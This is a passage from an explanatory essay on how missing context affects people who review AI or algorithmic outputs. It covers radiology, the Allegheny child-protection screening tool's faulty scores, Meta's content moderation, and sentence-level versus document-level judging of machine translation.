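Only the AI-first arrangement could leave a doctor without the history. A radiologist who gets the AI's summary of the records sees only what the AI selected as relevant, and if it leaves out the cough, the radiologist cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing. The experiment suggests that losing the history would do some harm, although it compared full history with none and did not test summaries. Rajpurkar and Topol seem to recognise the problem. According to Carey's *Informatics leaders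 propose AI model integration framework*, they think AI needs to get substantially better at managing context before hospitals can use this arrangement widely.

An AI-first arrangement can also take away the doctor's first reading. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays overnight. If a radiologist then reads those X-rays with the AI's findings in view, this is close to draft and check, and the roles are no longer very separate.

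It isn't clear, however, that losing the first reading matters. In the radiology experiment, the 35 participants who had already read every patient unaided gained no more from the AI than the others did. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion before theirs, 82% when it came afterwards, and 75% using ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, but the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is probably not chance. Neither study measured how often people caught the AI's errors, which can fall even when the average score rises.

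In the doctor-first arrangement, the radiologist has the patient's history and makes the first reading. This gives up most of the possible time savings, and the radiologist still has to check that the AI's report matches what they found. That should be easier than checking a reading they didn't make.

The experiment gives the most support to case allocation, which Rajpurkar and Topol favour. Doctors don't see the history or make the first reading in the cases that the AI clears, but radiologists do both in the cases they handle alone. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, used a more cautious version in which a radiologist still read every examination. The proposal is weakest for cases that the AI and the radiologist share, because the experiment found that this arrangement was rarely best.

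Rajpurkar has since suggested a rule for those cases, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases where its predictions are confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. Clinicians would therefore get only cases where the AI's predictions are uncertain, and in the experiment uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. The AI did help radiologists who were unsure, but its most useful predictions were confident ones, and under this rule the AI would already have read those cases.

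The argument for giving people the leftover cases also depends on their having information the AI lacks. CheXpert did not receive the patient's history, but newer systems may. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a system that uses the X-ray and basic patient history to draft a report for a radiologist to edit. When the AI also has the history, the radiologist has less to add, and more of the AI's report reflects evidence the radiologist has already taken into account.

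### Withheld context and unused context

A doctor can fail to use a piece of context because it is withheld, meaning that the doctor has no way to get it at their stage of the process. The context may also be available but unused, because the doctor doesn't look at it or doesn't let it change their judgment.

In the radiology experiment, the researchers withheld the patient's history from some radiologists, and those who received it did slightly better. But they told every participant that the AI used only the X-ray, and nobody could start until they had correctly answered a question about this. The radiologists therefore knew that the AI's prediction was based on the same image they were looking at. If the researchers' model of the radiologists' behavior is right, the radiologists still treated the prediction as independent evidence. More information about the AI would hardly have helped,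 because they already knew what it used.

The same problem arises in the more ordinary task of reviewing drafts. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, twenty primary-care doctors answered patient messages with the help of AI-drafted replies. Four of the eighteen drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors and sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

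The poor catch rate, about a third, may have had causes other than missing context. Suppose a draft tells a patient to keep taking a drug that another doctor stopped last week. A reviewer who can't open the patient's record can't catch the error, however careful they are. A reviewer who can open the record may still miss the error because they don't check it. If the advice would be wrong for any patient, the reviewer needs only medical knowledge and attention to catch it. The simulation didn't compare doctors who had the record with doctors who didn't, so it can't show how many more errors the record would help them catch.

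Doctors may leave a patient's record unopened because they lack time. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary-care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds each. Looking up a patient's medication could easily take that long. A clinic that introduces AI drafts to save time may also expect doctors to get through messages faster, which could leave them too little time to open the record even when they have access to it.

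AI scribes listen to a consultation and write a summary of it. They are a useful contrast because the doctor has heard everything the scribe heard and has also seen the patient. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 users of these tools, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes. 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Some of that 16% may have better software or patients with simpler problems. Others may be signing notes that they could correct from memory if they read them closely. The survey can't measure how many errors got through, since doctors can report only the ones they noticed.

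## Child-protection screeners who caught wrong risk scores

Since August 2016, the people who answer the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have received a computer-generated risk score for most of the families that callers report. They still take the call and read the family's records themselves, so they know about the case independently of the score, like a doctor who sat through the consultation before correcting an AI scribe's note. A technical fault made many of the early scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people in a real workplace follow bad advice from a machine, and they found that the screeners mostly didn't.

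### From the phone call to the decision

When a teacher or relative calls the hotline, a screener asks what has happened and then searches the county's databases for the children and adults involved. The databases cover earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and mental health care, among other things. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges physical or sexual abuse. For most other reports, such as those of neglect, the county can choose whether to investigate, and the score is meant to help with that choice.

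After the screener enters the details, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a number from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the screener's part takes 25 to 35 minutes on average.

The tool is a statistical model that the county's contractors built from past reports. For each child, the first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate, and whether the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory" flag, which a supervisor could overrule.

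All of this came from records. Until 2018 the model did not use the caller's allegations, and since then it has used only broad categories of them, such as "neglect". The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) still uses the tool, and DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as supporting professional judgment rather than replacing it. That is a fair description of the division of labour, because the screener still assesses the whole case, which is nearly the entire job.

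### The faulty scores

When the tool looked up a family during a call, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier reports could count as having none. The fault lasted until February 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova say the screeners didn't know about it, although the correct records were in the databases they used every day.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied decisions from the first 17 months and compared the score shown to the screener with one recalculated later from corrected data. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a follow-up with the same title, counted 10,946 reports on which staff had both a score and a choice. The score was too low for 5,836, too high for 2,652 and correct for 2,458.

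Most of the errors were small, with only about 10% of cases off by more than five points. Some of the differences weren't caused by the fault, because the county's information about a family can change after the call. But the fault had a large effect on the mandatory flags. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, 1,958 (69%) didn't. Only 41 reports had a flag they shouldn't have had.

The researchers' main test found that screeners didn't follow the score blindly. If they had, they would have treated all calls with the same displayed score alike, whether or not that score was correct. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the hotline sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. It also investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the calls whose recalculated scores were that low.

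Staff also seem to have made up for the missing flags. They investigated 77% of the families who should have been flagged, at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. The 77% overstates how often people corrected errors, because staff already investigated 65% of families with equally high recalculated scores before the tool existed. Many of the families missing a flag also still had fairly high scores on the screen, so the tool's advice was less wrong than it would seem from the missing flag alone.

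Staff did less well when the score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff clearly discounted such scores only in the highest range. Even there, staff investigated 57% of the cases that shouldn't have been flagged, not much less than the 66% they investigated among all flagged cases. Fogliato and colleagues found signs that a wrong flag made an investigation more likely than no flag would have, and that these investigations less often led to help for the family. That would be over-reliance, but 41 reports are too few to be sure.

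Screeners may have a good reason for the asymmetry. Missing a child in danger is a much more frightening mistake than sending a caseworker to a family that turns out to be fine, so screeners need more confidence to dismiss a high score than a low one.

### Were the screeners right?

The researchers had no direct measure of which children were in danger, so they couldn't directly check whether screeners made the right decisions when they departed from wrong scores. The closest measure they had was whether a caseworker opened a case and offered the family services after an investigation. Among the investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers did this for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for only 15% of the others. The screeners therefore seem to have picked out families who needed attention.

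This evidence has two weaknesses. Nobody investigated the families that the hotline turned away, so we can't tell from the figures how many children it missed. The errors also weren't random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's characteristics how wrong its score would be. They also compared families with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the kind of allegation, the month and the screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct, and the odds that an investigation would lead to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high.

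The families with scores that were too low were probably at greater risk than even the corrected scores implied. Screeners may have investigated them because of something alarming in the call, without suspecting that the score was wrong. This makes no difference to the child, but it means that screeners could get individual cases right for years without discovering that the tool was broken, as they did. Someone had to compare the model's inputs with the records across many families to find the fault.

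The screeners did use the tool to some extent, which matters because a screener who ignored every score would also be unaffected by wrong ones. After the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for families who qualified for a mandatory flag on the corrected data, and fell from 61% to 49% for everyone else. No such shift had occurred between 2015 and the first half of 2016, before the launch.

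It is less clear whether the staff's overrides helped overall. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other universities compared the staff's decisions with a simple rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the rule was right 51.0% of the time and the staff 46.5%. After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the staff were right more often than the rule, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers no longer think the data show which is better.

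Even a stable result would have been hard to interpret, because a decision counts as accurate in these figures if it matches the outcomes the tool was built to predict. One of those outcomes is removal from home. As one screener pointed out to researchers, involving the agency makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

The finding on race held up better. In the corrected data, following the rule would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points, compared with 7.1 points for the staff. Part of the difference might be because the rule leads to more investigations overall, but Fogliato and colleagues still found a smaller gap for the staff (9 points, compared with 15) when they held the number of investigations constant. A smaller gap is only an improvement if the larger one was unwarranted, and we can't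 tell from these figures whether it was.

### What the screeners knew

To find out how screeners work with the score, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the agency. The staff described several cases in which they had information that the model lacked:

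- A family's score was high, apparently because the records linked the child to the father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child.
- Another family's score was low, but the caller had raised worrying details about a relative who was visiting. The model had no data on the visit.
- Some families had high scores after a string of earlier reports. From talking to the people involved, screeners concluded that separated parents were reporting each other as part of a dispute.

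In the last example, reading the same records as the model wouldn't have been enough to catch the error. Repeated reports do predict trouble on average, so it made sense for the model to count them. Only someone who knew who was calling, and why, could tell that the reports meant little in this case.

This is a big advantage over the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, whose AI used the same image they did. A screener who disagrees with the score often has evidence that the score doesn't reflect. During the fault, screeners also had the advantage of reading correct records even when the model's inputs were wrong.

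According to Cheng and colleagues, screeners ran the tool only after they had gathered the information, assessed the risk and made a recommendation. Some made a game of betting on what the score would be. When a score surprised screeners, they discussed with colleagues where it could have come from.

The screeners knew little about the model. The county deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Their own theories about the model were partly wrong. For example, many thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, but extra children lowered it. Knowing the family therefore seems to have helped screeners catch wrong scores even though they knew little about how the AI produced them. They might have done better still if they had also understood the model, and several told Kawakami and colleagues that they would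 use the score more if they understood it.

Supervisors have less information than screeners because they read the screener's report instead of taking the call. They can consider the jailed father only if the screener mentions him. The two supervisors the researchers watched made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes.

This makes context a plausible reason for the screeners' success, but nobody has tested it. The interviews took place about five years after the launch, when the fault was long gone. No group of screeners worked from the score and a summary alone, so there is nothing to compare the full assessment with. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including having enough time and having learned the job before the tool existed. Distrust could be another, since some staff openly disliked the tool. A randomised experiment with deliberately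 wrong scores would be unethical because the cases involve real children.

Cheng and Chouldechova checked one of these explanations by comparing senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, with those who had started afterwards. The newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, which fits Bainbridge's worry about the loss of manual skills, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for the faulty scores. This is mildly reassuring, though the comparison ends in July 2018, so none of the newer screeners had used the tool for more than two years, and they worked in an open office among colleagues who remembered working without it.

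### Pressure to agree

A person can know that the AI is wrong and go along with it anyway. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory flag. No one had given them a limit, but they sensed there was one, and some admitted to approving investigations they thought unnecessary. They also had to explain each override on a form, and those who used it to report problems with the score said they got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right.

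The pressure also affected cases without a mandatory flag. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from not investigating to investigating after seeing a high score that was below the level for a mandatory flag, saying "I have to recommend it".

Staff believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. If so, the results from 2016 and 2017 may make the arrangement look better than it later was. The screeners still had the same context, but having more context doesn't help if people feel unable to act on it.

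### Later evaluations

Later studies mostly measure whether decisions improved once staff had the score, not whether staff catch its errors. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a study the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, who compared reports from before the launch with reports from October 2019 to March 2021, after the repair. Staff investigated more of the high-risk families and fewer of the low-risk ones, and fewer children were reported again or removed from home within six months. The gap in investigations between Black and white children shrank by about a third, though that could be chance. The county had also changed other policies between the two periods, and the second includes the first year of the pandemic, so the differences can't all be attributed to the tool.

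A randomised trial in a Colorado county avoids that problem. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that giving child-protection workers access to a similar score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations among low-risk children. Since staff in Allegheny made decisions that were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been, workers and scores each seem able to reduce racial inequality in the other's decisions. The trial varied whether workers saw a score, not whether the score was right, so the Allegheny fault remains the better evidence on catching errors.

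## Content moderators who see a post without its conversation

Allegheny's screeners could question the caller and read a family's records before they saw a score. Content moderators, who decide whether posts on social media break a platform's rules, usually have much less information. Software decides most cases alone, and people work through a queue of separate posts. Researchers have tested the effect of missing context by having people judge the same comments with and without the surrounding conversation.

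### From posting to appeal

Suppose that someone on Facebook jokes about an awkward phone call, and a friend carries on the joke with a reply full of swearing. A program called a classifier estimates how likely the reply is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the platform can remove the reply without anyone looking at it. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) presents this as a way to free reviewers for decisions that depend on context. (Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.)

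If the classifier is less certain, the reply may go to a person. Meta says it prioritizes posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. A post the classifier is unsure about can therefore reach a reviewer mainly because many people may see it.

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has a queue of posts to evaluate individually and can pass hard cases to specialists. Meta's *Training review teams* says the review tool has a standard layout, highlights slurs and explains certain words. Reviewers also get additional information "when necessary", but it is unclear how often, or whether that information includes the earlier conversation. A reviewer who sees the friend's reply without the joke before it has little to judge except the swearing.

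Reviewers also answer a narrow question. At least as of 2021, they marked a post as violating or not violating without recording their reasons, according to the *Wampum belt* decision from the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule Meta on individual posts. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so a reviewer who misreads the joke may cause the software to misclassify similar ones.

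If the reviewer removes the reply, the friend can appeal. Meta (2022) reported that people reviewed the vast majority of appeals, but software has decided some without a person looking at the post. In 2023, Meta's software removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both based on a classifier's score. The European Union's Digital Services Act now forbids platforms from deciding such complaints using software alone.

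A successful appeal may also reverse one removal without fixing its cause, much as people in Allegheny corrected individual cases without fixing what caused the faulty scores. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged, and its software acts on any copies it finds. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. Of the 215 users who appealed against the resulting removals, 98% succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

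### Judging comments with and without the conversation

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge whether 250 random comments from the Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave the discussion. One group of workers saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. Three workers from each group judged each comment.

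*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) describes a similar test on 8,018 tweets. Workers judged whether each tweet was abusive after reading the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets without the earlier ones.

| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged both ways | 250 | 8,018 |
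| Toxic or abusive without context | 11 (4.4%) | 1,472 (18%) |
| Toxic or abusive with context | 16 (6.4%) | 800 (10%) |
| Labels that changed | 13 (5.2%) | At least 672 (8.4%) |

Context made no difference to about 95% of the Wikipedia labels, but most comments were harmless either way, and context mattered much more for the few that weren't. If the labels made with context are right, workers without it missed 9 of the 16 toxic comments, and 4 of the 11 comments they called toxic were fine. Sarcasm can be hard to spot without context. One comment in the study, "Great argument!", looks friendly until you see that it answers someone who has just called another editor stupid.

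Some of the 13 changes probably had nothing to do with context, because two groups of three people will disagree about some comments even when they see the same thing. Pavlopoulos and colleagues didn't have a second group rate the comments without context, which would have shown how often this happens. Thirteen changes are also too few to show whether context usually makes comments seem worse. But a larger sample showed the same tendency. Workers called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic when they had context, compared with 0.6% of a different 10,000 when they didn't.

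On Twitter, context had the opposite effect and almost halved the number of tweets that workers called abusive. Much of the change involved swearing. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive fell from 0.77 without context to 0.39 with it. The phone call joke above is based on one of the tweets in this study.

Menini and colleagues also found that workers with context called 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet in the thread, and 6% when there were more than five. Part of this gap comes from the tweets themselves, since workers who saw them alone also called fewer abusive when they came from long threads (14%, compared with 20%). Context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42% when there was one earlier tweet and by 56% when there were more than five. More conversation therefore seems to help, but less than the drop from 12% to 6% suggests.

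The Twitter study probably overestimates how often context shows that a tweet isn't abusive. Its tweets came from an older collection, and many were no longer online. The researchers could retrieve only 38% of the tweets originally labelled abusive, compared with 55% of the rest. If users and Twitter had removed the worst abuse, the remaining tweets would include an unusually large share that only look abusive.

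A later study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), used comments from another site. Showing people the previous comment usually left the toxicity score unchanged, but when the score changed, it mostly fell. Wikipedia may differ because its editors expect one another to be civil, so hostility there is more often sarcastic, whereas friends on Twitter swear at each other for fun. A moderator who sees only the post could therefore miss polite insults and remove rude jokes.

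None of these workers were checking an AI's decisions, so the experiments didn't measure how often people catch AI errors. But Menini and colleagues also trained classifiers on both sets of labels, and the results suggest why reviewers without context might miss a classifier's errors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of abusive tweets a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best classifier, based on the language model BERT, scored 0.83 on abusive tweets when the labels came from people who had seen each tweet alone. When the labels came from people who had read the thread, it scored no more than 0.57, even when it was given the thread too. The gap remained when both training sets had equal numbers of abusive tweets.

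The program had learned to match the judgments of people who lacked context. If it removed a friendly joke because of the swearing, a reviewer who saw only the joke might well agree for the same reason. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had a similar problem, since they and the AI worked from the same image. BERT is an old model, and today's language models follow conversations much better. If a platform gives the model the whole thread but shows the reviewer only the post, the AI could have more context than the person checking it.

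Reviewers also have to use the context they get. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the discussion, the workers tended to ignore it completely. The researchers went back to showing only the title and the previous comment, and asked whether that comment was more, less or equally toxic. The question made workers read the previous comment, but it may also have made them more inclined to see toxicity.

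### The wampum belt

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision follows one post through the whole process. A wampum belt is a North American Indigenous art form in which shells are woven into pictures that record stories and agreements. In an August 2021 Facebook post, an Indigenous artist shared a photograph of a belt about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada.

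The belt's title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase that summed up the policy behind such schools. The post explained what each picture showed and said the artist's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story". Facebook's rules allowed people to quote hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness.

Two classifiers flagged the post the next day. One analysed the content and identified a possible rule violation with low confidence. The other predicted that the post might reach a large audience, so the system sent it to a reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region, who judged it to be hate speech and removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region upheld the removal. The post had received more than 4,000 views, and no user had reported it. Meta restored it and called the removal an "enforcement error" only after the Board selected the case.

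The two reviewers may not have known the history of the phrase, but Meta told the Board that they didn't need to, because the post itself stated its purpose. If they had the full text, they had enough context to make the right decision. They may have stopped at the first three words of the title, or read everything and still thought the rules required removal.

Meta couldn't say why the first reviewer got it wrong, because reviewers don't record their reasons. The Board suspected that reviewers had too little time or training, and that the two who reviewed this post might have known little about the oppression of Indigenous people in North America. It also criticised the internal guidance. This told moderators to remove hate speech when the user's intent was unclear and warned that a statement of intent would not always be enough, so a careful moderator could have followed it and still removed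 the post.

The second reviewer can't simply have deferred to the first, because Meta did not tell reviewers that a user was contesting an earlier decision or what that decision was. More likely, both made the mistake for the same reasons. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove one in ten posts of this kind. If their mistakes are unrelated, both reviewers will wrongly remove only one post in a hundred. If the mistakes all come from the same unclear guidance, the second reviewer will repeat every one of them, and both will wrongly remove ten posts in a hundred.

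The reviewers may also have misunderstood why they were checking the post. It was in the queue more because of its likely audience than its content. A reviewer who didn't know this might have thought it was there because the software had found something hateful.

### Telling reviewers that a user has objected

The Board recommended that Meta test whether reviewers are more accurate when they know they are reviewing a contested decision. Meta had told the Board that knowing this would bias reviewers. It might, since they could give in to the user or side with a colleague. But it could also make them read the post more carefully.

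Meta could settle the question fairly easily by taking removals that experts had already judged, giving them to reviewers as appeals, and telling a random half of the reviewers that the user had objected. Everyone would see the same posts, so the test would isolate the effect of knowing about the objection. Meta would need to count both the correct and the wrong removals that each group reversed.

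In January 2022, Meta responded that it already did this kind of work. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* describes two experiments, but doesn't compare reviewers who knew about an earlier decision with reviewers who didn't. The first experiment, in June 2018, let users make a second appeal and explain themselves in a text box. The reviewers knew that someone had already reviewed the post. They generally didn't find the users' comments useful, and only 2% of the information supported overturning the decision. Many users just expressed anger or disagreed with the rules.

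Even if only 2% of comments are useful, they may help reviewers catch a large share of wrong removals. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 contested removals are wrong, and that 20 users provide information that shows it. Those 20 comments could help reviewers catch 40% of the errors. To judge whether the text box was worth having, Meta would need to know how many removals were wrong.

In the second experiment, in December 2020, users could also choose a reason from a menu, such as that Facebook had misunderstood their intent. Meta said this could affect the outcome of appeals. In its March 2022 update, it said structured feedback might make reviews more accurate. Meta also used that update to close the Board's recommendation about telling reviewers, saying it would have "no further updates", and to move future studies of appeals under an earlier recommendation on letting users explain themselves.

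Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports that the company began letting users add context to their appeals on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. The Oversight Board says that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate-speech removals in February 2024, and that eight in ten of the users added context this way. A fifth of the users who did said they had meant to raise awareness, as the wampum artist had, and a third said they were joking. These figures show that people want to explain themselves, but not whether their explanations were true or helped reviewers make better decisions.

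### The case for narrow review

If reading more took an extra 30 seconds for each of those seven million appeals, it would add about 58,000 hours of work in one month. Meta similarly says it doesn't ask reviewers to record why they leave a post up because they would get through fewer posts. If a platform spends more time on each post without hiring more people, some harmful posts will stay up longer or never reach a reviewer.

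A narrow question also makes it easier to treat users consistently. In late 2021, Meta considered whether reviewers should weigh social and political context when judging possible bullying. It decided that it couldn't define such context consistently for ordinary review and that trying would make decisions too subjective, though specialist teams still consider it in cases that reach them. Meta's concern is reasonable, but consistency is only valuable if the decisions are good, and the two reviewers who judged the wampum belt post made the same wrong decision.

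Narrow review can also protect privacy. Showing a moderator the conversation around a post means showing them messages from people nobody has accused of anything, possibly in a private group.

Hiding the conversation may also protect moderators, because the messages around an abusive post are often abusive too. But if the platform uses the time saved to have each moderator judge twice as many posts, they may see just as much disturbing material. Using AI instead spares people more reliably. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur as saying that people disapprove when moderation traumatises workers, but complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it.

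The labelling experiments partly support narrow review, since most labels stayed the same with added context. They also suggest that context could help most in certain cases, such as replies that contain swearing. Software can help find these cases. After wrongly removing a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, Meta improved its detection of words and other signs that an image was about the disease. Over 30 days in 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

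### Language models take over reviews

People's share of the work was already small when Meta began replacing reviewers with language models. The Oversight Board wrote in 2024 that machines made most moderation decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company had been testing more advanced AI systems by the third quarter of 2025 and was starting to deploy them. In March, Meta (2026) announced it would extend them across its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools used large language models and that Meta would rely less on contractors.

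By June 2026, Meta's language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers that year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). People still usually handled appeals. The report also said that human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90%. Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), applies that figure to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) applies it to the review workload for specific formats.

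*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok is also moving to AI-first moderation.

The moderators who remain at Meta may have less time for cases that need context. In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that the company had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. They also said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts it shouldn't have. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

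Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better on average and still do worse on posts that depend on context. Outsiders can't check Meta's figures without the test posts and the answers that Meta counted as correct. If those answers came from people who saw each post alone, removing the friend's joke would count as correct. The figures also vary a lot between announcements. daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* says early tests in March showed error rates falling by more than 60%, which may refer to a different kind of content.

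Meta's claims about its human reviewers are just as hard to verify. Meta says it has reviewers who know the cultures whose posts they review, and that it hires people from Mexico, for example, to review posts from there. Yet two reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region handled the wampum belt post. Meta later ran an experiment on whether reviewers' location affects their accuracy, but the March 2022 update mentions only the company's plan to brief the Board on the findings.

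Even the Oversight Board can't always get the evidence it needs. In 2021, it recommended that moderators judging satire have access to local staff and enough time to consult them. Meta reported that it had put adequate procedures in place, but according to the Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), Meta had not yet published information showing this. In the wampum case, the Board asked for data on how well the classifier performed and whether Meta had set its thresholds sensibly, but Meta said it didn't have enough time to prepare the data.

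## Translation errors that show only in the whole document

People who rated machine translations for WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems, saw single sentences in random order until 2019, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and there was no reliable difference between the scores for the machine's translations and those for the human translators'. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed the same translations to professional translators, both as single sentences and as whole articles. The system is long obsolete, but the experiment is still good evidence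 about how people judge a text with and without its context.

### The same translations, by sentence and by article

The raters had about 14 years' experience on average. They compared the machine's translation with a professional's and chose the better one or called it a tie. One group saw the Chinese original and judged which translation expressed its meaning more adequately. Another group saw only the translations and judged which was better English. Everyone judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged eight sentences. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers scrambled the words of one translation in some items. Raters failed to prefer the intact version in only 6 of 168 cases.

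| Question | What raters saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When people judged how well the translations conveyed the meaning, those who saw single sentences leaned towards the machine translation, but by a margin that could be chance. Those who saw whole articles preferred the human translation, and that result is probably not chance. When people judged the quality of the English, they preferred the human translation whether they saw single sentences or whole articles.

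This comparison isolates the effect of context better than most. In the Manchester smear trial, for example, screeners who saw less of the slide also worked faster. Here the translations stayed the same and the raters had no AI advice to follow, so over-reliance can't explain the change.

The comparison between sentences and articles is imperfect because the researchers sampled them separately. Someone who judges an article also judges about eight sentences at once, which could magnify a small difference in quality even if context didn't matter. That might explain the result for English. Excluding ties, raters preferred the human version of a sentence 62% of the time. If they judged each article by the majority of eight such judgments, they would prefer the human version about three quarters of the time, and they actually preferred it 69% of the time. But this can't explain the result for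 meaning, because the judgments of single sentences leaned towards the machine, and combining them would strengthen that lean.

Läubli and colleagues tested each row of results separately and did not test whether the sentence and article results differed. When raters judged meaning, the human translation won 46% of the sentence comparisons and 58% of the article comparisons, again leaving out ties. If all the ratings were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Several people rated the same articles, so the ratings were not independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

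The sentence figures also come from only two raters per question, because the researchers dropped the sentence ratings of anyone who had access to the articles the sentences came from. On meaning, the two remaining raters went from 46% for sentences to 58% for articles, the same shift as the whole group, so the change isn't just a result of adding different people.

### An app with three names

To see what reading whole articles had revealed, Läubli and colleagues looked at some articles where raters had disagreed about the individual sentences but strongly preferred the human translation of the whole article. One was a six-sentence story about a new app called 微信挪车. The professional translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used three different names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

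"WeChat Move" is a plausible name for an app, and a rater who sees only that sentence has nothing to compare it with. "WeChat mobile" would also look acceptable alone. A rater could object to "Twitter" only by checking the Chinese original, which has "WeChat". A reader of the whole article sees the name keep changing and might wonder whether the story is about three apps. A rater who checks one sentence, however carefully, can't find this inconsistency, because it appears only when the sentences are compared.

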